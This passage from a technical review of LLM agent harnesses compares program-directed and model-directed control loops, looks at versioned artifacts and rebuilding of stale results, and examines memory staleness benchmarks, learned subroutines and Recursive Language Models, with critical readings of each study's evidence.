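
Qi and colleagues also built an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. They tested it on *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent scored 86.8% with a limit of 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with a limit of 100 steps.

This is not a controlled comparison. The 86.8% covers only three parts of the benchmark (the Chrome browser, the operating system, and tasks that involve several applications), while the 72.1% covers all of it. This mismatch does not explain the gap, though, because Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5%, 91.7% and 60.2% on the same three parts on the leaderboard, or about 70% overall if every task counts equally.

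The two agents also had different tools. *GUI Agent Harness* (Fzkuji, 2026) explains that the agent can choose a "general" action, which gives the model a command line and access to files. One such step can contain a long series of commands, so 15 of them may involve more work than 15 clicks. A tight step limit normally lowers the score a lot. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. The leaderboard run of Sonnet 4.6 did not allow actions written as code. The same model scored 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that did allow them.

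The individual scores have problems too. The team left out 10 of the 101 multi-application tasks because it lacked the login credentials, and gave partial credit on 11 others. Counting the omitted tasks as failures would lower the multi-application score from 79.8% to about 72%, still well above the leaderboard's 60.2%. For Chrome, Fzkuji announced a score of 93.5% on 23 March 2026, two weeks before rebuilding the agent to follow the paper's recommended design. Qi and colleagues report the same 93.5% and do not mention a new run.

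Even without these problems, the result would be weak evidence about whether a program should choose the next step. The program repeats a fixed cycle in which it takes a screenshot, has the model check the last action and plan the next one, and then carries out the plan. It stops the run after 15 steps. But the model still picks every action and declares when the task is finished. This is closer to an agent loop with a compulsory check than to the loop over eight pages. A proper test would keep the model, tools, tasks and limits the same and change only whether the program or the model chooses the next step.

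*StateAct* at least holds the model fixed. Its harness has the main agent work mostly through code, hands clicking to a separate agent, and checks the saved result for faults such as missing files. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 20.6% to 26.9%. The harness changes several things at once, so the gain can't be credited to the final check alone.

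### A controller that can refuse

*Structured Cognitive Loop for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Kim, 2025) comes closer to a controlled experiment. In its design, the model proposes actions but cannot carry them out. The harness first retrieves the task state from an external memory. The model then proposes an action and names the stored facts that support it. A controller checks that the conditions for the action hold and that the same call has not already run. If both checks pass, a tool carries out the action and the harness saves the result in memory. The cycle repeats until the controller finds that the goal is met or the budget has run out.

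Kim compared this loop with ReAct and three other prompt-based agents, giving every agent the same model and tools. The tasks were to choose and book a destination according to temperature thresholds, to draft an email and send it only if the recipient was in a contact list, and to generate an image only if a condition held. Each agent attempted 120 versions of each task.

| | Structured Cognitive Loop | Prompt-based agents |
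|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 86.3% | 70.5–76.8% |
| Redundant tool calls per task | 0.47 | 0.89–1.12 |
| Unsupported statements per 100 tool calls | 1.2 | 4.3–5.2 |

Kim then removed parts of the system and reran the travel task. Success was 80.1% without the external memory and 78.6% without the controller. With both removed, it fell close to that of the prompt-based agents. This suggests that both parts helped, although the 86.3% is an average over all three tasks and so is not an exact baseline for the travel task results.

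The prompts also differed. The prompt in Kim's loop included an instruction to base proposals on stored evidence, and Kim credits that instruction with part of the drop in unsupported statements. The paper does not name the model, so it is hard to tell whether the gain would carry over to current models. The tasks also suit the design unusually well. A programmer could write the travel rule as a few `if` statements that would choose the right city whenever the temperature readings were correct. A loop like Kim's is more useful when a user states the rule in their own words and nobody has turned it into code.

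Kim's illustration of the loop also shows what such a controller can miss. The user asks the agent to check whether two cities are hot, then fly to Miami if both are, go to the hot one if only one is, and send an email if neither is. "Otherwise", the agent should draw the weather, but the first three instructions cover every case, so it should never draw anything. In Kim's walk-through, only Miami is hot. The model proposes to book the flight and draw the weather, and the controller approves both. At the end, the controller accepts the drawing as optional and safe. The controller stores facts and checks for repeated calls, but neither lets it detect that the model has misread the request.

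### Who directs existing agents

Most existing agents leave the choice of the next step to the model. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and classified 42 of them (60%) as agent loops. That figure is only a rough guide. Wei acknowledges that the selection was subjective, and the published list of agent loops has 50 names, although its heading gives the total as 41. Several projects also appear in two categories.

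Rombaut's study is smaller but based on a close reading of each agent's code. In nine of the 13 coding agents, the model chooses the tools and directs the work throughout. Prometheus divides control between the model and a state machine. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the program sets the order of the stages. In Aider, the user chooses which files the model sees and starts each round of edits. The program then runs the tests and sends any errors back to the model to try again, up to a fixed number of times.

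These labels are simplifications, because 11 of the 13 agents combine several kinds of loop. AutoCodeRover's program requires searching before patching, but the model decides what to search for over many turns. Moatless Tools can run the same inner agent in a simple loop or under a tree search, depending on a setting. Wei lists Codex as a state machine, while Rombaut lists it as a ReAct loop. Both descriptions may be fair, since a program can manage the phases of a session while the model chooses the actions within them.

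The popularity of the agent loop doesn't show that it works better. Qi and colleagues point out that one prompt can replace pages of control code, which makes the loop much easier to build. Rombaut chose not to compare the agents' scores because developers had tested them with different models.

### When the steps are unknown or the plan is wrong

The best reason to let the model choose the next step is that for many tasks nobody can list the steps beforehand. When an agent investigates a bug in unfamiliar code, the file it should read second depends on what it finds in the first. An unexpected error message may show that the whole approach is wrong. A model in an agent loop can respond to the message immediately, while a pipeline can do so only if its author anticipated that kind of surprise. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at research calculations in physics in an ordinary agent loop, which shows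 how well a strong model can direct its own work.

Qi and colleagues accept this point. They limit their claim to workflows with a known structure and say that a model may be better at directing open-ended research. Wei similarly recommends more flexible software when a task's structure emerges only during the work, and expects the drawbacks of a strict graph to outweigh its benefits on tasks of one to three steps.

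A program will also carry out a wrong plan exactly as written. Suppose the third of the eight pages contains only a notice that the article has moved to a new address. The loop summarises the notice, adds the summary to the list and continues. A check that eight summaries exist will pass. A model choosing the steps itself would probably follow the link to the new address. Qi and colleagues make this criticism of systems in which a model writes a complete plan before a program executes it, but it applies equally to plans written by people.

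Salesforce describes faults of this kind in Agent Script. If the condition that makes a tool available remains true after the tool has run, and the instructions do not tell the model to stop, the model may call the tool repeatedly. Another fault occurs when a setting that displays a tool's result directly to the user ends the model's turn immediately, so any checks the developer placed after the turn never run. But a fault in the control code tends to recur under the same conditions, so it is easier to reproduce and fix than an occasional model error.

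A programmer can also hard-code only the known parts of a task. For an instruction such as "explore this code for security issues", Qi and colleagues suggest a loop in which the program sets a maximum number of steps and decides when to stop, while the model chooses what to examine at each step. The program can guarantee that the search ends within the step limit and that the final checks run, but the model may still look in the wrong files. Some harnesses go further and let the model write the control code during the run.

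## How can intermediate work be stored so that it can be reused and revised?

A harness can store each intermediate result as a separate record with an address, a version, a list of the results it came from and a mark showing whether it is still current. When something changes, a program can use these records to decide which results to rebuild and which to keep.

A program can control the order of its steps without saving their results for later reuse or revision. The loop over eight web pages keeps its summaries in a variable, which disappears when the program ends. If page 5 changes a week later, the program has to summarise all eight pages again.

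### From a saved message to an artifact

An intermediate result stored in this way is called an artifact. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) sets out what an artifact's record should contain. Its example is an agent that advises a health system on whether to expand telehealth (remote medical appointments). The agent first summarises the evidence on topics such as usage, payment and costs. It organises the claims this evidence supports into a matrix and lists the conflicts it can't resolve. It then writes decision criteria, an implementation plan, a recommendation and a final memo.

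A message in the transcript would hold only the text of the criteria. An artifact record might look like this:

```
address:     criteria:v2
family:      criteria
role:        decision criteria
scope:       telehealth:baseline
status:      active
made from:   claim_matrix:v2, tension_analysis:v2
replaces:    criteria:v1
content:     the first year must be budget neutral
```

A later step can use the address to request these criteria directly. The role, or type, indicates what kind of content to expect, and the family groups all versions of the criteria. The status distinguishes the active version from those it replaced. This status applies only within the scope, because the agent might be working on a second scenario with different criteria.

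A later step normally requests the active criteria in its scope, and the harness looks up which version is active. If the harness finds two active versions where there should be one, it should report a conflict instead of choosing between them. Some new artifacts, such as research notes, can be kept alongside earlier ones, but a corrected claim matrix has to replace the faulty one because a later step might otherwise combine the two.

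A record of intermediate work needs to include the version of each artifact a step used, as well as its type. *GRADE* (2026), which compares ways of representing an agent's work as a graph, gives the example of MetaGPT, a system of agents with different roles. MetaGPT fixes the type of artifact each role reads, but not which version a step used. If someone later corrects a plan, it may be unclear whether the work based on it used the old version or the new one.

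An artifact holds a product of an agent's work rather than a record of how the model reasoned. A transcript, by contrast, contains everything in order, including drafts and abandoned ideas, without marking which part is the result. The harness usually discards the chain of thought after each answer. An agent's memory is more like an artifact because it also lasts between sessions. But most memory systems are designed to find past items that resemble the current question, and have only weak ways of tracking what replaced an item or what depends on it.

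Storing every piece of intermediate work as an artifact would add overhead, because each artifact needs a status and may need rebuilding. Rosen and Rosen suggest creating a separate artifact when a later step will use the result, a person will want to review it, or someone is likely to change it. By that test, the criteria would be stored separately, but a formatting draft would not.

### Working out what to rebuild

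Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, describe a way to decide what to rebuild, which they call execution lineage. The work forms a graph without cycles, in which each step may read only the artifacts that it declares as inputs. The harness computes an identity for each step v:

kᵥ = h(σᵥ, xᵥ, {kᵤ : u ∈ pred(v)})

Here σᵥ is the step's specification, xᵥ is a hash of its inputs, and the last term contains the identities of the steps immediately before it. The hash function h turns these into a short string that in practice changes whenever any of them changes.

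Before running a step, the harness looks for a stored result with the same identity. If it finds one, it restores that artifact instead of generating it again, which is called replay. If it doesn't, the old result is invalid and the step runs again. Each step's identity includes the identities of the steps before it, so a change invalidates everything downstream and nothing else.

Suppose the first telehealth memo is finished when management decides that the expansion must be budget neutral in its first year. Someone revises the criteria step, with these effects:

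| Artifact | Made from | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence digests | Source documents | Kept |
| Claim matrix and list of conflicts | Evidence | Kept |
| Criteria | Claim matrix, list of conflicts | New version replaces the old |
| Implementation plan | Criteria | Rebuilt |
| Recommendation | Claim matrix, list of conflicts, criteria, plan | Rebuilt |
| Final memo | Plan, recommendation | Rebuilt |

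The claim matrix keeps its identity because none of its inputs have changed. The plan's identity changes because it includes the identity of the criteria, and the identities of the recommendation and the memo change too. The agent writes a new recommendation but reuses the stored claim matrix, so it doesn't have to go through the evidence again.

Compilers have long worked this way, but the method suits language models less well. According to *Incremental Consistency Execution for Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2026), most classical methods of updating results assume that the program is purely functional, meaning that the same input always gives the same output without side effects. They also assume that the software can identify exactly what has changed and can tell whether two outputs are equivalent by comparing their structure.

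Model calls often break the first and third assumptions. A model may write a different plan each time it runs, so running the step again may not reproduce an old plan, though replay can restore it exactly. Two plans with different wording may also mean the same thing. The formula can also cause unnecessary work. Fixing a typo in the prompt for the criteria would invalidate the plan, the recommendation and the memo, even if the new criteria were identical. Unless the specification includes the model and its settings, the harness will keep reusing results from an old model after an upgrade.

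Reusing a stored output can be a mistake even when a step's inputs haven't changed. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (2025) warns that storing the outputs of non-deterministic calls can change how a program behaves. In self-consistency, for example, if the harness returned the stored output for every identical prompt, a vote over 40 samples would count the same answer 40 times. Including a sample number in each step's inputs would prevent this.

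### Two tests on the telehealth memo

Rosen and Rosen tested replay with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. They compared three systems. The first, which they call a loop, received the previous memo, the current sources and an ordinary request for an update. The second received the same material plus a description of what had changed. The third used graph replay, and its harness had the description of the change, the stored artifacts, the dependency graph and a list of what to rebuild that was derived from the graph.

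In one test, new information arrived about recruiting and staffing, which the memo did not depend on, so the right response was to leave the memo unchanged. In the other, an edit to the criteria required budget neutrality in the first year and controls on usage. Each system ran three times on each test.

| | Loop | Loop told what changed | Graph replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated update** | | | |
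| Memo preserved exactly | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Staffing material added to memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| **Edit to the criteria** | | | |
| Memo reflected the edit | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Consistency across artifacts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Input tokens | 11,404 | 11,464 | 8,461 |
| Time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

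The loop rewrote the memo after the unrelated update even when it was told what had changed. After the edit to the criteria, all three systems produced a memo that reflected the new constraint. A reader who saw only the memo would have rated them equally, but they differed in whether the memo still agreed with the artifacts behind it. Replay was slower in this test because it rebuilt the artifacts one after another, using two model calls.

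The study is very small, with three runs per system on one topic, all using one model. The Rosens both work at ThruWire and were testing their own implementation. More seriously, only the replay system received the dependency graph. The Rosens disclose this and defend the test as a comparison of whole systems, but the graph effectively contained the answer to the first test, since no path led from staffing to the memo. The result confirms that the software follows the graph correctly, but does not show whether a model given the same graph would have made the same mistakes as the loops.

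The loops were also weak baselines. Each made one model call and wrote a whole new memo, whereas a current coding agent could open the memo as a file and change one paragraph or leave it as it was. A better test would give such an agent the same dependency graph in a text file. Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that a stronger loop might narrow some of the gaps and that mistakes in the graph would reduce replay's advantage.

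Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, isolated the effect of following dependencies between records. Suppose an agent has recorded that a hotel has rooms, recommended the hotel on that basis and then planned a trip around it. If the hotel sells out, the note, the recommendation and the plan all need a new status. PACMI follows the links from the first record to the others. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the justification for each belief and withdrew the belief when its justification failed.

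The system made 3 errors on 300 questions, and 11 when Wang and colleagues switched off the step that follows the links. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case contained only six memories, so the model nearly always saw the new information even without that step. As in the Rosens' second test, tracking dependencies kept the stored records correct without clearly improving the next answer. Tracking them might matter more with thousands of records. But here too the system received a correct graph, and building one from ordinary text is a separate problem.

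### When old results still look current

Models often fail to infer that stored information is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, then asks for help planning the week's commute. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the tests correctly.

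When asked directly whether an old fact still held, it was right 92% of the time if the new remark was about the same matter, such as a change of address, and 69% of the time if the change was indirect, as with the leg. When the question assumed that the old fact was true, these figures fell to 30% and 14%. All the models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems in the study, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered more than half of those wrongly. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that marks each old memory as active or stale when new information arrives, and bases its answers on the active ones. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. GPT-4o-mini is a weak model, and the gain may be smaller for a strong one.

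Old versions of a fact can mislead a model even when the current version is listed first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two stores on 468 questions, such as which team an athlete plays for now. Both stores always listed the same current fact first, but one also returned older versions below it. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% and 68.4%. Showing the year beside each fact raised the lower scores to 98.3% and 95.7%, so a correct date can largely replace a status mark.

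An incorrect date can lead a model to follow an outdated note. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen3 models an outdated note together with current evidence from an authoritative source. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the plain note but always followed the most misleading version, which looked newer than the evidence. When Hu and Ramachandran resolved the conflict before the model saw it, all four model sizes were almost always right.

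A status mark is useful only if later steps check it. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system already in use, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. In a test on 150 facts, the top result was current 34.7% of the time with the default search and 83.3% after Murshed made the search use them.

Overwriting or deleting old versions avoids this problem but loses the history, which auditors may need. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a system in which a model rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. PACMI, which kept the old text and changed its status, answered all of them correctly. Deletion can also remove the wrong facts. When Murshed let Qwen2.5-14B edit the stored facts nearest to each new one, the model deleted some facts about people and organisations that the new fact did not mention.

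### Results that were wrong from the start

The identity formula can detect that an artifact's inputs have changed, but not that the artifact was wrong to begin with. If the claim matrix misstates a rule about payment for remote appointments and its inputs haven't changed, the harness restores the same mistake at every update. The plan, the recommendation and the memo can still score perfectly on consistency because they all match the matrix. As Rosen and Rosen put it, "Durability does not imply truth." A loop that rereads the sources every time is more wasteful and less stable, but it has another chance to catch the error.

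An incomplete list of dependencies causes a similar problem. Suppose the coding agent stores the finding that three modules depend on a function, and lists those three files as its inputs. If a programmer adds a fourth module that uses the function, none of the listed files changes, so the finding keeps the status "active" even though it is now false. An agent that relies on it may break the fourth module. To catch this, the harness would have to treat the whole repository as an input, and then almost any edit would invalidate the finding.

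### Storing procedures as well as results

A stored claim matrix is useful only for work on the same question, while a stored procedure, such as a method for checking claims against evidence, can help with new questions. Some systems keep both. In *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026), agents write rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from given ones. The system can reuse a rule written for one question to answer later questions about other people or things, and it updates its results when the rules or facts change.

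*Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (Lei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can extract procedures from its own past work. The system, ARISE, first runs an ordinary ReAct agent on about 75 training problems of one kind, such as murder mysteries, and keeps the runs that reached the right answer. A model labels each step in those runs by what it does, such as "verify alibi consistency", and merges similar labels. For each of the most common labels, usually up to five, the model reads five examples and writes a subroutine with a name and a description of the procedure.

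On a new problem, these subroutines replace the agent's original tools. If the agent asks for an analysis of one suspect's motive, for example, a separate call to the model receives the full procedure, the mystery and the suspect's name, but not the agent's transcript. The call returns an analysis, and the agent chooses what to do next. The subroutine is a function like `summarise` in the loop over web pages, except that a model wrote its instructions from experience.

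Lei and colleagues tested this on five kinds of problem, including murder mysteries, meeting schedules and basketball contract rules. They also gave agents the same procedures as documents to read and as Python tools. The table shows average accuracy.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 49.6% | 69.3% |
| ReAct agent without stored procedures | 38.8% | 68.2% |
| Procedures as documents | 51.8% | 66.1% |
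| Procedures as Python tools | 48.3% | 69.8% |
| Procedures as subroutines | 67.4% | 77.7% |

Procedures worked better as subroutines, each run in a separate call, than as documents added to the agent's own context, even though the text was identical. But the separate calls were not enough by themselves. When Lei and colleagues replaced the procedures with a generic instruction, Gemini's average fell from 78.4% to 67.7%, slightly below the plain ReAct agent's. The comparison with Python is less fair because the Python versions matched keywords and patterns, which is a poor way to judge a suspect's motive.

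Learning the subroutines and running the tests cost about eight times as much as the plain agent with DeepSeek-V3 and three and a half times as much with Gemini, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. In repeated runs with Gemini, the improvement over chain of thought was clear on two of the five kinds of problem and uncertain or absent on the other three. On 43 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 35 with subroutines and 34 with chain of thought.

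The method also needs successful runs to learn from. On a trip-planning task, the DeepSeek agent solved only two training problems, and the resulting procedures left its accuracy near zero. ARISE checks only the final answer of each training run, so a faulty step can enter the library if the run still reached the right answer. When the procedures are good, another model can use them. Those learned by Gemini 2.5 Flash improved Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ReAct agent by 10.7 to 32.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

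Many agents store procedures as skills, which are folders containing instructions and sometimes scripts. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared skills that agents wrote for themselves with a curated set. In three commercial harnesses, the curated skills raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while the self-written ones lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *SkillGenBench* (2026) similarly found that models have difficulty writing a reusable library before they know the tasks.

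*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that success rates fell when agents had to find useful skills in a large collection, partly because they could not tell which ones were worth loading. Skills still helped on a general test of command-line tasks, where finding them and adapting them to the task raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

An error in a stored procedure can spread further than an error in a stored result, because the agent may repeat it on every similar task. Execution lineage could limit the damage if the harness treated the procedure's text as part of a step's specification. Correcting the text would then change the identity of every step that had used it, so the harness could determine which artifacts to rebuild.

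## What happens when the model writes its own control structure?

A model that writes its own control program can divide up a task that no programmer planned for and work through inputs far longer than its context window. The program's loops run exactly as written, as a developer's would. But the model writes a new program on every run, so nobody has tested or approved it beforehand, and a weak model may write a bad one.

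The main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced in *Recursive Language Models* (2025). Like an ordinary language model, an RLM takes in a prompt and returns a response, but the harness never puts the whole prompt into the model's context.

### A prompt stored in a variable

The harness first starts a Python session, which runs code one piece at a time and keeps its variables between pieces. The harness then stores the prompt in the session as a variable. Keeping long material outside the context for the model to read in parts is called context offloading. The root model, which directs the work, receives only a short description of the variable, such as its length and first few characters.

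The root then writes code to inspect the prompt. The harness runs the code and adds it to the root's context, along with a shortened version of its printed output. This cycle repeats until the code stores an answer in a variable reserved for the answer. The harness returns the contents of that variable.

The code can also call a language model. Each sub-call starts with a fresh context containing only the text that the code passes to it, and the code stores the reply in a variable. Because sub-calls are ordinary function calls, the root can put them inside loops.

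One test task gives the model 787 trivia questions, each with the ID of the user who asked it. The model has to list every pair of users who both asked about a concept or an abbreviation. The data does not label the questions by type, so a model has to read each one. A simplified program for this task might be:

```
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(questions), 100):
    labels += classify(questions[i:i+100])

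users = find_matching_users(questions, labels)
answer = [(a, b) for a in users for b in users if a < b]
```

Here `classify` makes a sub-call and the rest is ordinary code. In one run, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder wrote a program much like this and found 131 matching users, who form 8,515 pairs. The program is structured like a developer's loop over web pages, except that the model wrote it after looking at the data.

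### A similar loop that works less well

Zhang and colleagues compare this design with a more conventional agent loop, which can also run code and make sub-calls. The conventional loop puts the prompt in the model's context and summarises the history when the context is full. Summarising loses details, which is a serious problem when the answer depends on nearly every line.

The conventional loop also requires the model to write the final answer itself, so the answer can't be longer than the model's output limit. An RLM can instead return a variable that its code has built up from many pieces. In the conventional loop, the model also has to write out every sub-call separately, which is impractical for ten thousand sub-calls, while an RLM can launch that many with a few lines of code.

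The root's context still grows. If each turn adds c tokens and the context window holds K, the root has at most K/c turns. But each turn can launch any number of sub-calls, so the root's window doesn't limit how much text the system can process.

### Results with GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs with GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for sub-calls. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about code repositories. BrowseComp-Plus questions require combining facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. The answers in OOLONG are totals over a long list of trivia questions, and the answers in OOLONG-Pairs are pairs of users, as in the example above.

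| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Loop that summarises when full | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, prompt in context | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
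| RLM, one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. In a recursive language model (RLM) with more than one level, a sub-call can be a complete RLM that writes its own code and makes further sub-calls.

Context offloading accounts for most of the gain when the input is too long for the model. The BrowseComp-Plus documents did not fit in GPT-5's 272,000-token window. Moving the prompt into a file raised OpenCode's score from 0 to 94.0, slightly above the RLM's 91.3. The difference between the two is only about four of the 150 questions, but OpenCode's score shows that an ordinary coding agent can do this task without an RLM when the prompt is stored in a file.

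One run shows why sub-calls add little here. The question was about a festival named after a fish stew, and the documents totaled 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 guessed the names of some likely dishes and places and looked for them with ordinary text search. It then made one sub-call to read a promising article and two more to check the answer. The run cost about 8 cents.

Sub-calls are more useful when the answer depends on the meaning of nearly every line. On OOLONG, they raised the RLM's score from 36.0 to 56.0. Without them, the RLM did worse than GPT-5 alone, probably because code can count labels but can't reliably classify a question as being about a person or a place. In runs with Qwen3-Coder, the version without sub-calls used keyword matching instead.

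OOLONG-Pairs is different because its input fits easily in GPT-5's window, so the jump from 0.1 to 43.9 without sub-calls can't come from making room for the prompt. Much of the gain probably comes from using code to build a list of thousands of pairs. An agent that could run code but kept the prompt in its context and wrote its own answer scored 24.7. Adding one level of sub-calls raised the 43.9 score by 14 points, and two more levels added another 18. The test has only 20 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

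The tests favour tasks with long inputs, and GPT-5 is now an old model. Newer models may do much better on the two tests whose inputs already fit in the context window, though even GPT-6 Astra's million-token window could not hold the BrowseComp-Plus documents. RLMs also help little on short prompts. On the three tests where Zhang and colleagues varied the length, the RLM consistently beat GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens.

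### When the model writes a bad program

In its run on the pairs of users, Qwen3-Coder built the list and stored it in a variable. Five times, it then checked the list and classified the questions again. When the harness prompted it for an answer, it wrote one from its own context instead of returning the variable, and that answer was wrong.

More levels of sub-calls did not reliably help Qwen3-Coder either. On CodeQA it scored 66.0 without sub-calls, 56.0 with one level, and 44.0 with up to three. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to syntax errors, which become more damaging when every sub-call also has to write code.

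The cost of an RLM run is hard to predict because the model decides how many sub-calls to make. The median RLM run with GPT-5 cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few long runs pushed the average up. On OOLONG, the RLM averaged $0.43 per run and GPT-5 alone averaged $0.14. On one simple counting task, Qwen3-Coder made hundreds to thousands of sub-calls, while GPT-5 made about ten. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt against making too many sub-calls.

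Choosing how to divide the task can be the hardest part. Zhang and colleagues also tried an RLM on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many dependent steps. The RLM raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. They then told the model to list the subproblems and their dependencies, solve each one in a sub-call, check the result, and store it for later steps. The overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%.

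Without the harness, similar advice lowered GPT-5.2's overall score to 28.6%. So the model needed both some human help to make the plan and the harness to carry it out.

### Training on short tasks inside the harness

GPT-5 had no special training for this work and followed a prompt explaining the Python session. In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab studied training a model inside the harness in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In separate runs, they trained the model without a harness, as an RLM, and in two other harnesses. For the RLM, they trained only on the root's output, not on the sub-calls.

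The model working alone often earned higher rewards than the RLM on the short tasks, but its skill carried over poorly to the long ones. The RLM's scores on the long tasks, however, rose along with its scores on the short ones.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that each call to the model receives a familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new, which they call "locally in-distribution". Suppose a list grows from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. A model that reads the whole list receives an input unlike anything in its training. An RLM can use almost the same program, with eight times as many loop iterations, and each sub-call still receives a batch of the usual size.

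Some evidence supports this explanation. The root's code on long tasks resembled code from successful training runs, and on OOLONG the sub-calls were about as accurate as in training. But familiar code did not always work on long inputs. With Pi, a conventional coding-agent harness that has sub-agents and keeps the prompt in a file, the model learned habits that worked only on short ones, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

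The training also transferred between subjects. For example, an RLM trained to find texts in a similar style improved at finding similar mathematics problems. Both tasks require comparing and ranking many items, so the root could use the same strategy while the sub-calls handled the new subject.

The 64-fold figure comes from only one task, finding and reproducing particular passages among many similar ones. The RLM's prompt included advice on planning and on giving work to sub-calls. Without that advice, the model learned a method for this task that did not carry over to long inputs. Results on the other five tasks, which were 2 to 16 times longer than in training, were roughly the same with or without the advice.

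### RLM-27B

Transfer was weaker on eight harder benchmarks that did not share an obvious strategy with the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore built training tasks for each benchmark. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from the benchmark and had it work out a program that could solve them. Claude then made up new tasks that the same program could solve, but with different content.

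In the training tasks for three of the benchmarks, when the root's code made a sub-call to get help with a subproblem, the software returned a prepared answer instead of running a model. This works because the root is learning to divide the task and combine the results, which it can do without a model solving the subproblems. Prepared answers also save a lot of computation, since real tasks may need hundreds of slow sub-calls.

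Zhang and colleagues collected about 8,000 successful examples of the root's work, plus about 1,500 of sub-calls for one benchmark, and trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate them, producing RLM-27B. The table shows average scores across the eight benchmarks, including those of models trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

| | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
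| RLM, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on made-up tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM-27B | – | 58.5 |

After training, RLM-27B also used about half as many tokens in total and reached the 40-turn limit in only 1% of runs, down from 33%. It used sub-calls in 97% of runs, up from 43%.

The gains were uneven. RLM-27B improved from 51.4 to 82.0 on a benchmark of very long documents, but only from 64.8 to 64.9 on BrowseComp-Plus. The training tasks imitated the benchmarks' structure, so the average is weak evidence of how the model would perform on tasks unlike those it trained on. Some of its skill also came from Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that had chosen the programs.

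To test whether RLM-27B could combine what it had learned, Zhang and colleagues chained four tasks so that solving each one revealed the next. They chose tasks that the model solved 97.5% of the time individually, but it completed only 55.2% of the chains because it worked through all four tasks in one growing context. After more training, it learned to solve one task and pass the rest to a new RLM with a fresh context, which raised its completion rate to 77.5%. If the tasks had been independent, it should have completed at least 90% of the chains, so combining them still lowered its success rate.

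Simply advising RLM-27B to pass the rest on lowered its success rate to 47.2%. The original Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the advice and even worse with the extra training, perhaps because it could not solve the individual tasks reliably.

### A theory of why isolation helps

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a mathematical reason why hiding most of the history might help a model learn. They compare a model that reads the full record of its work with one that solves each subproblem in a separate context. Let x be the full record and Π(x) the part that concerns the current subproblem. The correct next step depends only on that part:

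f(x) = g(Π(x))

They assume an idealised learner that picks the rule with the shortest description among those that fit its training data. A standard result then limits its error on new examples of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

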